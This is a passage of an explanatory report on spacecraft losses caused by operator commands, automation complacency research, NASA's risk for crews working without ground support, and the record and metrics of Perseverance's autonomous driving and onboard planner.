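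Rehearsal helped at Purgatory and during Spirit's memory repair. But SOHO's simulator lacked some of the software changes made on the real spacecraft, and rehearsing Viking's battery change on a model with the same outdated memory map would not have revealed the error.

In all four losses, the mistake damaged the spacecraft's ability to point itself or its antenna, which threatened the link that operators needed to correct the mistake. The commands that rescued the rovers didn't put contact at risk in this way. This suggests that any command that can affect power, pointing or communication should get the most careful review, and that operators should read the changed memory back before they rely on it.

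The type of machine may explain part of this pattern. All three recovery attempts involved rovers, which can sit still on the ground without tumbling or turning their panels away from the Sun. Three of the four losses involved spacecraft in flight, where a careless command is more dangerous because the spacecraft must constantly control its orientation.

Seven famous cases also can't show how often intervention helps or harms. Controllers sent 269,500 commands to the two Viking orbiters alone, according to Mudgway, and commands that work don't lead to accident reports. Even a perfect match between one factor and the outcome would be weak evidence. If three of the seven cases share a feature at random, the chance that they are exactly the three recovery attempts is one in 35. With four unrelated features to compare, the chance of at least one such match is about one in nine.

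Not all of these losses are evidence against operator takeovers. Operators sent the fatal commands to Viking 1, Phobos 1 and Mars Global Surveyor as part of routine maintenance or software updates, when there was no emergency. Only SOHO's operators were trying to recover a spacecraft when they lost it.

SOHO is also a fairer comparison, because a later team recovered the same spacecraft. *SOHO's Recovery* describes how experts from ESA and Matra Marconi Space, which had built the spacecraft, assembled within hours of hearing the news. On July 23, radio astronomers found SOHO by bouncing radar off it from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. It responded to a signal on August 3 and sent telemetry on August 8. Engineers then gradually thawed its fuel, and on September 16 they fired its thrusters to stop it spinning and turn it back toward the Sun.

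Operators lost the spacecraft in less than six hours while trying to save a few hours of observing time, and recovering it took 83 days. The recovery team had more experts and no observing schedule to keep, so patience alone doesn't explain its success. But the spacecraft was in far worse condition by then than on the first evening, when the operators needed only to wait and check one gyro.

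## Keeping operators informed and practised

SOHO's operators switched off a working gyroscope because they were wrong about the state of the spacecraft. Automation can make such mistakes more likely. When a machine runs itself reliably for months, its operators get little practice at running it and have little reason to follow what it is doing, but they still have to take over when something happens that its software can't handle.

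### Three ways to be unready

Suppose an astronaut is watching a robotic arm follow a path that its software has chosen, and the arm's elbow drifts toward a solar panel. She may not know where the elbow is because nothing has required her to look, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. She may see the gap closing but over-trust the hazard-avoidance software, assuming it will stop the arm. Or she may recognise the danger and take the hand controllers, but move the arm the wrong way because she last practised months ago and has lost some of her skill.

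Each problem needs its own remedy. A better display would show the operator the arm's elbow, but it wouldn't improve her steering. Practice with the hand controllers wouldn't make her doubt the software, though seeing it fail in a simulator might. Accidents often combine these problems. The commander who lost control of the Progress at Mir had last used a simulator about four months earlier, and he also couldn't see the station clearly.

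### What the experiments found

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested a similar situation in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. Thirty-six people played the part of an astronaut moving a simulated robotic arm to set positions. One automatic system recommended camera views and another helped to control the arm's path. The experimenters varied how much of the job these systems did, from supplying information to carrying out the action. In some runs, either the path control or the hazard avoidance failed.

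More automation steadily improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, performance suffered severely among the people who had relied on the most automation. Li and colleagues saw this as support for existing concerns that people stop checking reliable automation and follow its advice when it is wrong. They recommended a medium level of automation, which still helps with routine work but makes a catastrophe less likely.

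The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues roughly quantifies this trade-off. For each of 18 experiments, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and checked whether people's results rose or fell as automation increased. A score of +1 means that a result always rose, −1 means that it always fell, and 0 means that there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
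|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These scores describe the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size, so −0.34 doesn't mean people did 34% worse. The score for taking over fell to −0.90 in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Only two of the six experiments in that comparison appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so designers have limited evidence for treating that step as a boundary.

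The robotic arm experiment also isn't fully independent evidence, because Li and Wickens worked on both it and the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis included a then-unpublished study by the experiment's four researchers, which was probably this experiment.

### Experts may cope better

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. They argue that results from simple tasks, which a student can learn in a few hours, are a poor guide to complex work. Only one of those four experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after taking over, and it found no effect. One result is not enough to show that experts are unaffected, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about them either way.

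Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which crews of licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator with different amounts of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the crews' awareness improved as the automation increased, and that they didn't perform any worse when something failed.

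In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that testing the trade-off required the software guiding the operators to fail. (They call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.) In the simulation, a valve in the plant stuck open while the software kept working. They also point out that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what those readings were. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

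The point about the valve is valid, but Mars rovers face both kinds of failure. When a rover slips on a sand ripple and its software correctly stops it, the operators are in much the same position as the nuclear crews, whose results are reassuring. When the planning software itself has a bug, they are closer to the people whose robotic arm failed.

Mars rover operators also have more time than most people in these experiments. They have hours to work out why a rover stopped, whereas someone steering a robotic arm may have seconds. They can also rehearse failures, as cosmonauts do when instructors plant faults in a simulated docking. None of the 18 experiments trained people by letting them see the automation fail first, so the results may overstate the danger for a team that practises this way.

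### Seeing what the planner decided

A rover team can recover its awareness after a surprise only if the rover has sent the right data. Perseverance's On Board Planner makes this harder than the old fixed timetable because it builds about 16 schedules on an average sol. By late January 2025, Reich and Chien had counted 6,917 scheduling runs across 257 plans, or about 27 runs for every plan that people sent. Each run involves many smaller decisions about which activities to place where in the schedule.

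The rover could record all of this, but sending it to Earth would use up downlink that scientists want for their own data. Instead, it sends PlanSummary, a compact snapshot of the whole schedule that shows the state of each activity and the conditions at the start and end of the scheduling run.

If the summary looks odd, engineers rerun the decision on Earth with a tool called test_gen. It shows each step and reconstructs the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and the equipment each activity would use.

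Suppose the summary shows that the rover never took a picture planned for the afternoon. If the rerun shows that the planner rejected every possible start time because the battery forecast was too low, operators know to check the energy estimate. Without the rerun, they might spend a shift testing a working camera.

This explanation reflects how the planner made the decision, because it repeats the decision instead of producing a plausible story afterwards. But it starts from the same information the planner used, so if a temperature table is wrong, the rerun will repeat the mistake, and someone has to compare the table with the real temperatures. It also arrives too late to change the decision, and nobody will ask for it unless the summary surprises them. That was one reason to teach operators which odd choices to expect before the planner took over.

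Showing operators more of what the automation is doing doesn't always help them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that operators benefited when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment failed to find the same benefit when it carried out whole procedures. The On Board Planner is closer to automation that carries out whole procedures, so JPL would be unwise to assume that good telemetry alone keeps its operators alert.

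### From 85 experts to a crew of four

This problem is harder on crewed missions, because most of the people who understand the vehicle stay on Earth. NASA tracks about 30 risks to astronauts, including the "Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture". This is the risk that a crew will be unable to deal with an unexpected critical malfunction, or will make a dangerous mistake in a procedure, because the people, equipment and information on board don't work together well enough without live help from the ground.

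*Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021) reports that NASA created this risk after 2019 by combining five others: the design of the vehicle, its computer displays, its automation and robots, the crew's training, and the design of their tasks. Combining them makes sense because a crew facing a failed cooling pump needs a display that shows the fault, training to understand it and a part they can reach. If any one of these is missing, the other two may not be enough.

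*NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) gives the ratings of this risk for different missions. NASA scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5.

| Mission | Likelihood | Consequence | NASA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 5 | 2 | Accepts the risk |
| Lunar orbit | 5 | 2 | Must reduce the risk or refine its standards |
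| Lunar surface | 5 | 3 | Must reduce the risk |
| Mars preparation, under a year | 5 | 4 | Must reduce the risk |
| Mars, 730 to 1,224 days | 5 | 5 | Must reduce the risk |

The likelihood is already rated at the top of the scale for the space station. Only the consequence changes with distance, because a station crew can call mission control, receive spare parts and go home.

More than 85 specialists on the ground are currently available to help with a problem on the station. They cover 22 separate jobs and have about 660 years of console experience in total. An average crew of four has about 91 years of relevant experience, so each astronaut has, on average, roughly three times as much as each controller but has to apply it to a much wider range of work.

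A controller takes about two years to qualify as an operator, then spends more years specialising in one system, and uses that knowledge constantly. An astronaut has about two years of basic training and two more for a particular flight. The flight training covers 19 subjects, from electrical power to medicine and photography, and the astronaut may forget some of it before launch. A crew landing on Mars would also have last used a full simulator months earlier.

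Such a crew would almost certainly need this knowledge. The station has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that required urgent diagnosis. At that rate, a mission of 730 to 1,224 days would have between three and six. If they occur at random, the chance of completing even the shorter mission without one is about 3%. A new vehicle could easily have more incidents than the station. The Apollo missions averaged three urgent problems each, although every mission lasted less than two weeks.

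Mission control would still help, but slowly. In an example from Buckland and colleagues, the crew's report takes 20 minutes to reach Earth, controllers work on it for 15 minutes, and their answer takes another 20 to return. The crew would receive advice based on the vehicle's condition 55 minutes earlier, which may be good enough for a slow leak but would be almost useless during a fire.

### What NASA wants to develop

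Buckland and colleagues argue that astronauts need progress in engineering, artificial intelligence, mission control support and crew training. They reject the claims that engineers can prevent every serious fault, that artificial intelligence will deal with such faults, that mission control can carry on despite the delay, and that more training will prepare the crew for everything.

By 2025, an AI model was drafting routes for Perseverance, so Gore and colleagues were too sweeping when they claimed in 2021 that AI could help people with problems but could not solve them. But route planning is a familiar task with years of examples, and engineers had a proven simulator to check the result. A crew may face a fault that nobody has seen before in a vehicle with almost no flight history, and four tired people would have to judge whether the AI's diagnosis was right.

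NASA's more recent presentation *From Space to Street* describes onboard systems that would automate as much as is safe and work with people on the rest. The crew would observe and solve problems flexibly, and mission control would handle everything that wasn't urgent. This division suits the communication delay, but it would give the crew even less practice, because they would be left with rare, difficult faults and few routine ones to learn from. It can work only if astronauts also rehearse faults during the flight.

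The research that Buckland and colleagues recommend would help with parts of this. They want:

- simulations that test whether a crew can solve problems without live help
- more sensors, and displays that bring their data together
- AI that watches for trends and abnormal readings
- virtual or augmented reality to guide repairs
- ways for crew and ground to work together despite delays and interruptions
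- vehicles that are easier to diagnose and repair, with parts that a crew can make on board

Ease of repair belongs near the top of this list because engineers have to design it in from the start. NASA can improve a crew's display software by radio after launch, but it can't move a pump the crew can't reach.

NASA researchers have also studied how flight controllers handle problems in station training and in real events, to design displays that would let a crew do the same. This is a sound way to begin, but designers can't assume that an astronaut has a flight controller's expertise in a single system.

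The case for this work rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Gore and colleagues admit that nobody has systematically measured how a crew's performance changes as ground support decreases. Much of their evidence comes from aviation, accident reports and astronauts' comments. NASA could learn a good deal by delaying its help when station crews rehearse faults, while keeping real help available on call.

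### Working on Martian time

Rover teams keep their experts together on Earth, but the experts also have to stay awake. In the first months after a landing, Mars teams usually work on Martian time, so that each shift begins when the rover's data arrive. Because a Martian day is longer than an Earth day, the shift starts about 40 minutes later every day and moves around the clock in about 36 days.

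In 2008, sleep researchers led by Laura Barger studied people who lived on Martian time for 78 days while operating NASA's Phoenix lander. They offered 19 of them blue light panels to help shift their body clocks, and measured their sleep, performance and hormone rhythms. Most (87%) adapted to the Martian day. But they slept only about six hours even when their body clocks matched their shifts, and less than five when they didn't. Their performance and alertness declined after 21 or more hours awake.

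Adapting to Martian time is therefore possible, but it doesn't prevent fatigue. An unprepared team might do worse, since these people had light panels and training about sleep. The danger is greatest early in a mission, when the team knows its new machine least. Spirit's memory fault, for example, occurred on its eighteenth sol.

Perseverance's planners later moved to ordinary weekday shifts, which are much easier to sustain. However, the rover's data sometimes arrive too late for the day's shift, so the team has to plan more than one sol without seeing the results of the last plan. This trade-off is worthwhile for a healthy rover that can stop itself, but in an emergency the team might have to go back to working whenever the rover is awake.

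### A smaller team for Perseverance

Perseverance's robotics team has had as many as 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53.2% of the team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, which implies a starting size of 47. JPL replaced only ten of them, so the team would have shrunk to about 32. If all ten newcomers stayed, nearly a third of the team had been in the job for less than 16 months.

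| Reason for leaving | People |
|---|---|
| A job at another company | 7 |
| JPL layoffs | 5 |
| Another job at JPL | 4 |
| A change in JPL's rules on remote work | 4 |
| Budget cuts to the team | 4 |
| A return to university | 1 |

More than half of these departures followed from the layoffs, the budget cuts and the new rules on remote work, all of which were decisions by JPL or its funders. Good training can't quickly make up for losses on this scale, because a new rover planner normally trains half-time for about a year and needs experienced colleagues to learn from.

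The team also lost several leaders, including the lead and deputy lead of the mechanisms group, which looks after motors and brakes. Around October 2023, the mission had consolidated its motor experts in that group. This was a reasonable way to end duplicated work, but it left the mission more vulnerable when the group's two leaders departed. JPL has since filled all the lost leadership posts except the mechanisms deputy.

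The Eaton fire, which destroyed neighbourhoods close to JPL, added to the strain. The laboratory closed to all but emergency staff on January 8, 2025, and the mission suspended operations for 12 days. The rover could safely wait, so the pause only delayed its work. When work resumed, 17.6% of the robotics team still couldn't live at home, and they took months to return to their usual number of planning shifts. Their colleagues covered the extra shifts by putting off longer-term work.

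Putting off that work does harm that doesn't show in daily results. The rover kept driving and set its one-sol distance record that June. But at the end of 2025, the team still hadn't finished testing the new driving features from the August software release, partly because it was short-staffed. A team under pressure naturally puts the next day's plan first, and testing, tools and training suffer.

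Some skills, such as software repair, can depend on a few people. Engineers can send a rover a "hot patch", a small software correction that doesn't require a full new release. Curiosity's team sent 13 in the rover's first ten years, about one every nine months. Perseverance's team has sent two, about one every 30 months, because managers are more cautious with a rover that may have to hand its samples to a later mission.

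That caution avoids some risky changes, but it also means the team rarely practises a repair it might need in a hurry. At the end of 2025, Perseverance had no formal procedure for hot patches. Two of its engineers had developed Curiosity's procedure while leading that rover's software work. Writing one for Perseverance and rehearsing it on the duplicate rover would take little effort, and it would be much easier while both engineers are still on the team.

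## What the operating record shows

A shrinking team needs to know whether the work it leaves to the rover is still going well. Supervised autonomy works if the machine gets more done than it would if people planned every step, without becoming more likely to be lost or harder for operators to take control of. NASA publishes much more about how far its rovers drive than about how often operators have to intervene.

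### Which record Perseverance broke

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres, just past the 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity drove during its mission. NASA (2026) announced this as a record for total distance. Gohd (2026) explains in *Mars rover tracks from a historic drive* that Verma's (2026) *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* marked the same milestone, so the "longest drive" is the whole journey since landing. That day's drive covered only 91.31 metres, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*.

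The title is easy to confuse with an earlier record, the 411.7 metres that Perseverance covered on June 19, 2025, which NDTV's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Breaks Record For Longest Road Trip On Mars* calls the "longest single drive".

A one-sol distance record is not good evidence of safe driving. Opportunity set its record of 219 metres on March 20, 2005, and less than six weeks later it buried its wheels in the Purgatory ripple. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance had beaten 219 metres on 37 sols by August 2025, which is more informative because one lucky stretch of flat ground can't explain it.

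Total distance can also rise for bad reasons. AutoNav's detours around the boulders of Snowdrift Peak made that crossing almost 50% longer. Wheel slip can add distance too, if the odometer counts wheel turns. Opportunity's wheels turned for almost 200 metres at Purgatory with hardly any progress, and Perseverance passed Opportunity's total distance by only about 60 metres. Distance also isn't the purpose of the mission. "More time driving means less time for science," one of Perseverance's planners said in a JPL news release that Energy Daily reprinted.

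### Five rovers compared

The table combines figures from Maimone and colleagues with figures from three news reports on the October record. The autonomous shares come from Gough (2026), *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, and Spirit's distance comes from Fakti.bg's *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for distance traveled on another planet*. For Curiosity's distance, Fakti.bg gives 38.07 kilometres and The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* gives 38.15.

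| Rover | Years of driving | Total distance | Share driven autonomously | Longest drive in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 104 metres | – | Less than 104 metres |
| Spirit | 2004–2010 | 7.7 kilometres | About 5% | Less than 219 metres |
| Opportunity | 2004–2018 | 45.16 kilometres | About 5% | 219 metres |
| Curiosity | Since 2012 | About 38.1 kilometres | – | Less than 219 metres up to 2021 |
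| Perseverance | Since 2021 | 45.22 kilometres | About 75% or 90%, depending on the definition | 411.7 metres |

Opportunity held the one-sol record until Perseverance beat it, so Opportunity's record is used as the upper limit for Spirit and Curiosity. Sojourner had only limited hazard detection. Gough's comparison of autonomous driving leaves out Curiosity.

Perseverance has averaged about eight kilometres a year and Opportunity about three, but AutoNav is only one reason for the difference. Opportunity ran on solar power, while Perseverance has a nuclear generator. Opportunity also had one computer for everything. Maimone explains in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* that autonomy on earlier rovers "meant slowing down" while that computer processed the pictures. The 5% share therefore reflects how much the software slowed driving at least as much as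 any doubt about its safety.

Curiosity is a fairer comparison because it is about the same size and also has a nuclear generator. Perseverance overtook its total on May 28, 2025, when Perseverance had been on Mars for 1,519 sols and Curiosity for 4,554. Maimone and colleagues credit this partly to the second computer and partly to a mission plan with long drives between sampling sites. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and the two rovers have never driven on the same ground.

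### Distance and speed by drive mode

Comparing modes on a single rover removes the differences in power and computers. These are Perseverance's figures up to sol 1710, in December 2025.

| Mode | Distance | Share of total | Driving time | Average speed | Most in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL (software chooses the path) | 31,857 metres | 75.28% | 343.8 hours | 93 metres an hour | 403 metres |
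| UNGUARDED (people choose it) | 9,911 metres | 23.42% | 120.2 hours | 82 metres an hour | 93 metres |
| GUARDED (people choose it, software can stop) | 257 metres | 0.61% | 2.8 hours | 91 metres an hour | 39 metres |

The difference in speed hardly matters because Perseverance drove for only about 467 hours in 1,710 sols, an average of 16 minutes per sol. Covering all the UNGUARDED distance at AutoNav's speed would have saved 13 hours in almost five years. The much larger benefit, shown in the last column, is how far the rover can drive in one sol. Rover planners never sent it more than 93 metres in a sol along a path they had chosen, whereas AutoNav took it 403 metres, mostly over ground that nobody could have checked in the rover's latest pictures.

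Planners choose the mode to suit the terrain, so even this small difference in speed is unreliable. These invented figures show how that choice can reverse a result.

| Who chooses the path | Easy ground | Hard ground | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 900 metres at 100 metres an hour | 100 metres at 60 metres an hour | 94 metres an hour |
| People | 600 metres at 105 metres an hour | 400 metres at 65 metres an hour | 84 metres an hour |

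In this example, the rover is faster on human-planned paths on both kinds of ground, but slower on them overall because people plan more of the driving on hard ground. Something similar happened during AutoNav's two-month gap in 2024, when every metre counted as human-planned. The bias can also make AutoNav look worse, since planners rely on it for ground they can't see. A fair test would compare drives on similar slopes with similar numbers of rocks. Better still, the team could choose the mode at random wherever it considered both safe.

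### Why one paper gives both 90% and 75%

Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, but their table lists 75.28% under AVOID_ALL, which they call the standard autonomous mode, and adding GUARDED raises the total only to 75.9%. In October 2026, Gough also put the autonomous share at about 90% of the distance.

Recent improvement can't explain the gap. AutoNav's share was 75.6% over the first 562 sols, so it must have stayed close to 75% between then and sol 1710. Even if the rover had driven every metre after sol 1710 in AVOID_ALL, the share would have been only about 77% when the rover broke the record.

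The most likely explanation is a broader definition of autonomy. The paper's graphs include a mode called MAPPING, which the table omits, and group it with AVOID_ALL and GUARDED as modes in which the rover analyses the terrain. The table defines UNGUARDED as following the path from Earth and ignoring any onboard image processing, so that row probably includes the MAPPING distance. If MAPPING accounted for about six of the 9.9 kilometres in the UNGUARDED row, the three terrain-analysing modes would add up to 90%.

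The paper's account of the record drive on sol 1540 doesn't fit this explanation. The rover mapped the ground for the whole drive, but Maimone and colleagues count only the 403 metres driven in AVOID_ALL as autonomous.

The 90% could instead be a share of drives. The Straits Times' *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* reports that, according to project manager Steven Lee, the rover does 90% of its drives autonomously. If a drive starts with 20 metres along a human-planned path and continues for 100 metres under AutoNav, it could count as one autonomous drive, although the software chose the path for only 83% of the distance.

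The 75% figure better measures how often the software chose the path, because a rover that maps the ground while following a human-planned line doesn't use the map to decide anything. Drive modes also don't show whether a person or an AI drafted the waypoints, so they can't be used to identify JPL's two AI-planned drives.

### What the On Board Planner added

Chien reports that in more than 400 plans up to December 2025, the rover carried out over 12,000 activities under the On Board Planner's control, drove over 20 kilometres, took over 100,000 images and collected more than ten rock cores. These totals are good evidence that the planner can run a rover for a long time, but they don't show what it added, because a rover on a fixed timetable also drives and takes pictures. For example, the planner was in control when Perseverance collected its sample with possible signs of ancient life, but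 operators could probably have collected it using a fixed timetable.

Perseverance drove about 24 metres per sol before the planner took over and about 26 afterwards. This comparison is rough, and the small rise could have other causes, since the early sols included the checks after landing and the later ones included the climb out of the crater.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. Productivity could mean activities completed, hours of observation or sols needed to reach a goal, and the baseline could be the rover's earlier years or a simulation of the same sols under the old system. JPL's other published results don't establish which measure or baseline was used, but they help in judging whether the gain is plausible.

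The closest published measure comes from Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which optional activities added about 7.7% to the compulsory ones in the same plans. Operators using a fixed timetable might have included some of these optional activities anyway, so the planner's contribution could be smaller. The figure also counts a quick picture and a long rock analysis equally.

Chien considers it more valuable to avoid "recharge" sols. If the rover finishes its work with more charge in the battery, the team doesn't have to set one aside before the next demanding activity. If a sampling campaign takes 11 sols, including one for recharging, removing that sol lets the rover do the same work in ten, which is 10% more science per sol. With the full 7.7% gain from optional activities, saving one sol in 48 would be enough to bring the total gain to 10%. The reported gain is therefore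 plausible, although this calculation doesn't confirm it.

The planner may also improve SHERLOC's measurements without increasing the number of observations. Under the old system, operators allowed extra heating time for this mineral-mapping instrument, so it often worked at temperatures outside its ideal range. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or start the observation early if the instrument is ready.

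*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the planner has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. Less idle time doesn't necessarily mean more science, because a rover that finishes early and then sleeps with a full battery has done no more science. Chien, Francis and Gaines are members of the team behind the planner, so they have an interest in the result.

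JPL could measure the gain more directly by reversing one of its tests. Before the changeover, engineers converted old timetables into the planner's format and ran them in simulation. Engineers could now ask operators to write old-style timetables for sols the planner has already run, without telling them how those sols turned out. Running both versions with the same temperatures and activity lengths would show how much science each completed.

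### Counting interventions

Lee's statement to Reuters, which The Straits Times published, also describes the autonomous drives as having no human intervention. That is true while the rover is moving, but it is also true of UNGUARDED drives, because nobody on Earth can get a command to the rover in time to change a drive in progress. People intervene between drives, when they change a route, a limit or a mode.

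NASA doesn't count these interventions in a uniform way. For example, a sand ripple stopped Perseverance on sol 548. The rover needed three attempts to cross it, and planners changed its slip limits twice. This could count as two failed drives, two interventions, one delayed crossing or, as the rover's team described it, a success. All four are accurate, but only the first two show that the rover needed help.

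An intervention could mean any change people make because the rover stopped or because they no longer trust its software with a decision it normally makes. Setting routine waypoints wouldn't count, but raising a slip limit after a fault would, and so would switching from AutoNav to a human-planned path because of the terrain. With that definition, missions could publish a small set of measures together.

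| What to count | Compared with | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that end early, by cause | Drives attempted and kilometres driven | Short, cautious drives make the rate per drive look better |
| False stops, where a review finds no danger | All protective stops | Looser limits reduce false stops but increase the risk |
| Missed stops and near misses, such as hard braking | Kilometres driven | A team may not notice every near miss |
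| Interventions | Kilometres driven and sols | One difficult slope can dominate the average |
| Sols lost before normal work resumes | Each stop | Weekends and missed relay passes add to the delay |
| Staff hours spent planning and checking | Each sol of work | A smaller team may simply be checking less |

Missions should report false stops and missed stops together, because a team could eliminate false stops by switching off every limit. They should also report how many times each kind of error could have occurred. Perseverance's arm had three false stops as it left its stowed position, which could be many or few depending on how often the arm made that movement. Missions should also report the figures separately for each kind of ground, since the trouble near Lookout Hill was not visible in the average for visual odometry. The planner's 25 incident reports would be more useful alongside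 a comparable count from the old system.

Near misses are especially important because accidents are too rare to measure risk well. Perseverance has driven 31.9 kilometres in AVOID_ALL without a disabling accident. If such accidents were equally likely on every kilometre, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 10.6 kilometres. NASA hopes the rover will drive 100 kilometres in all, so this record is weak assurance for the remaining 55.
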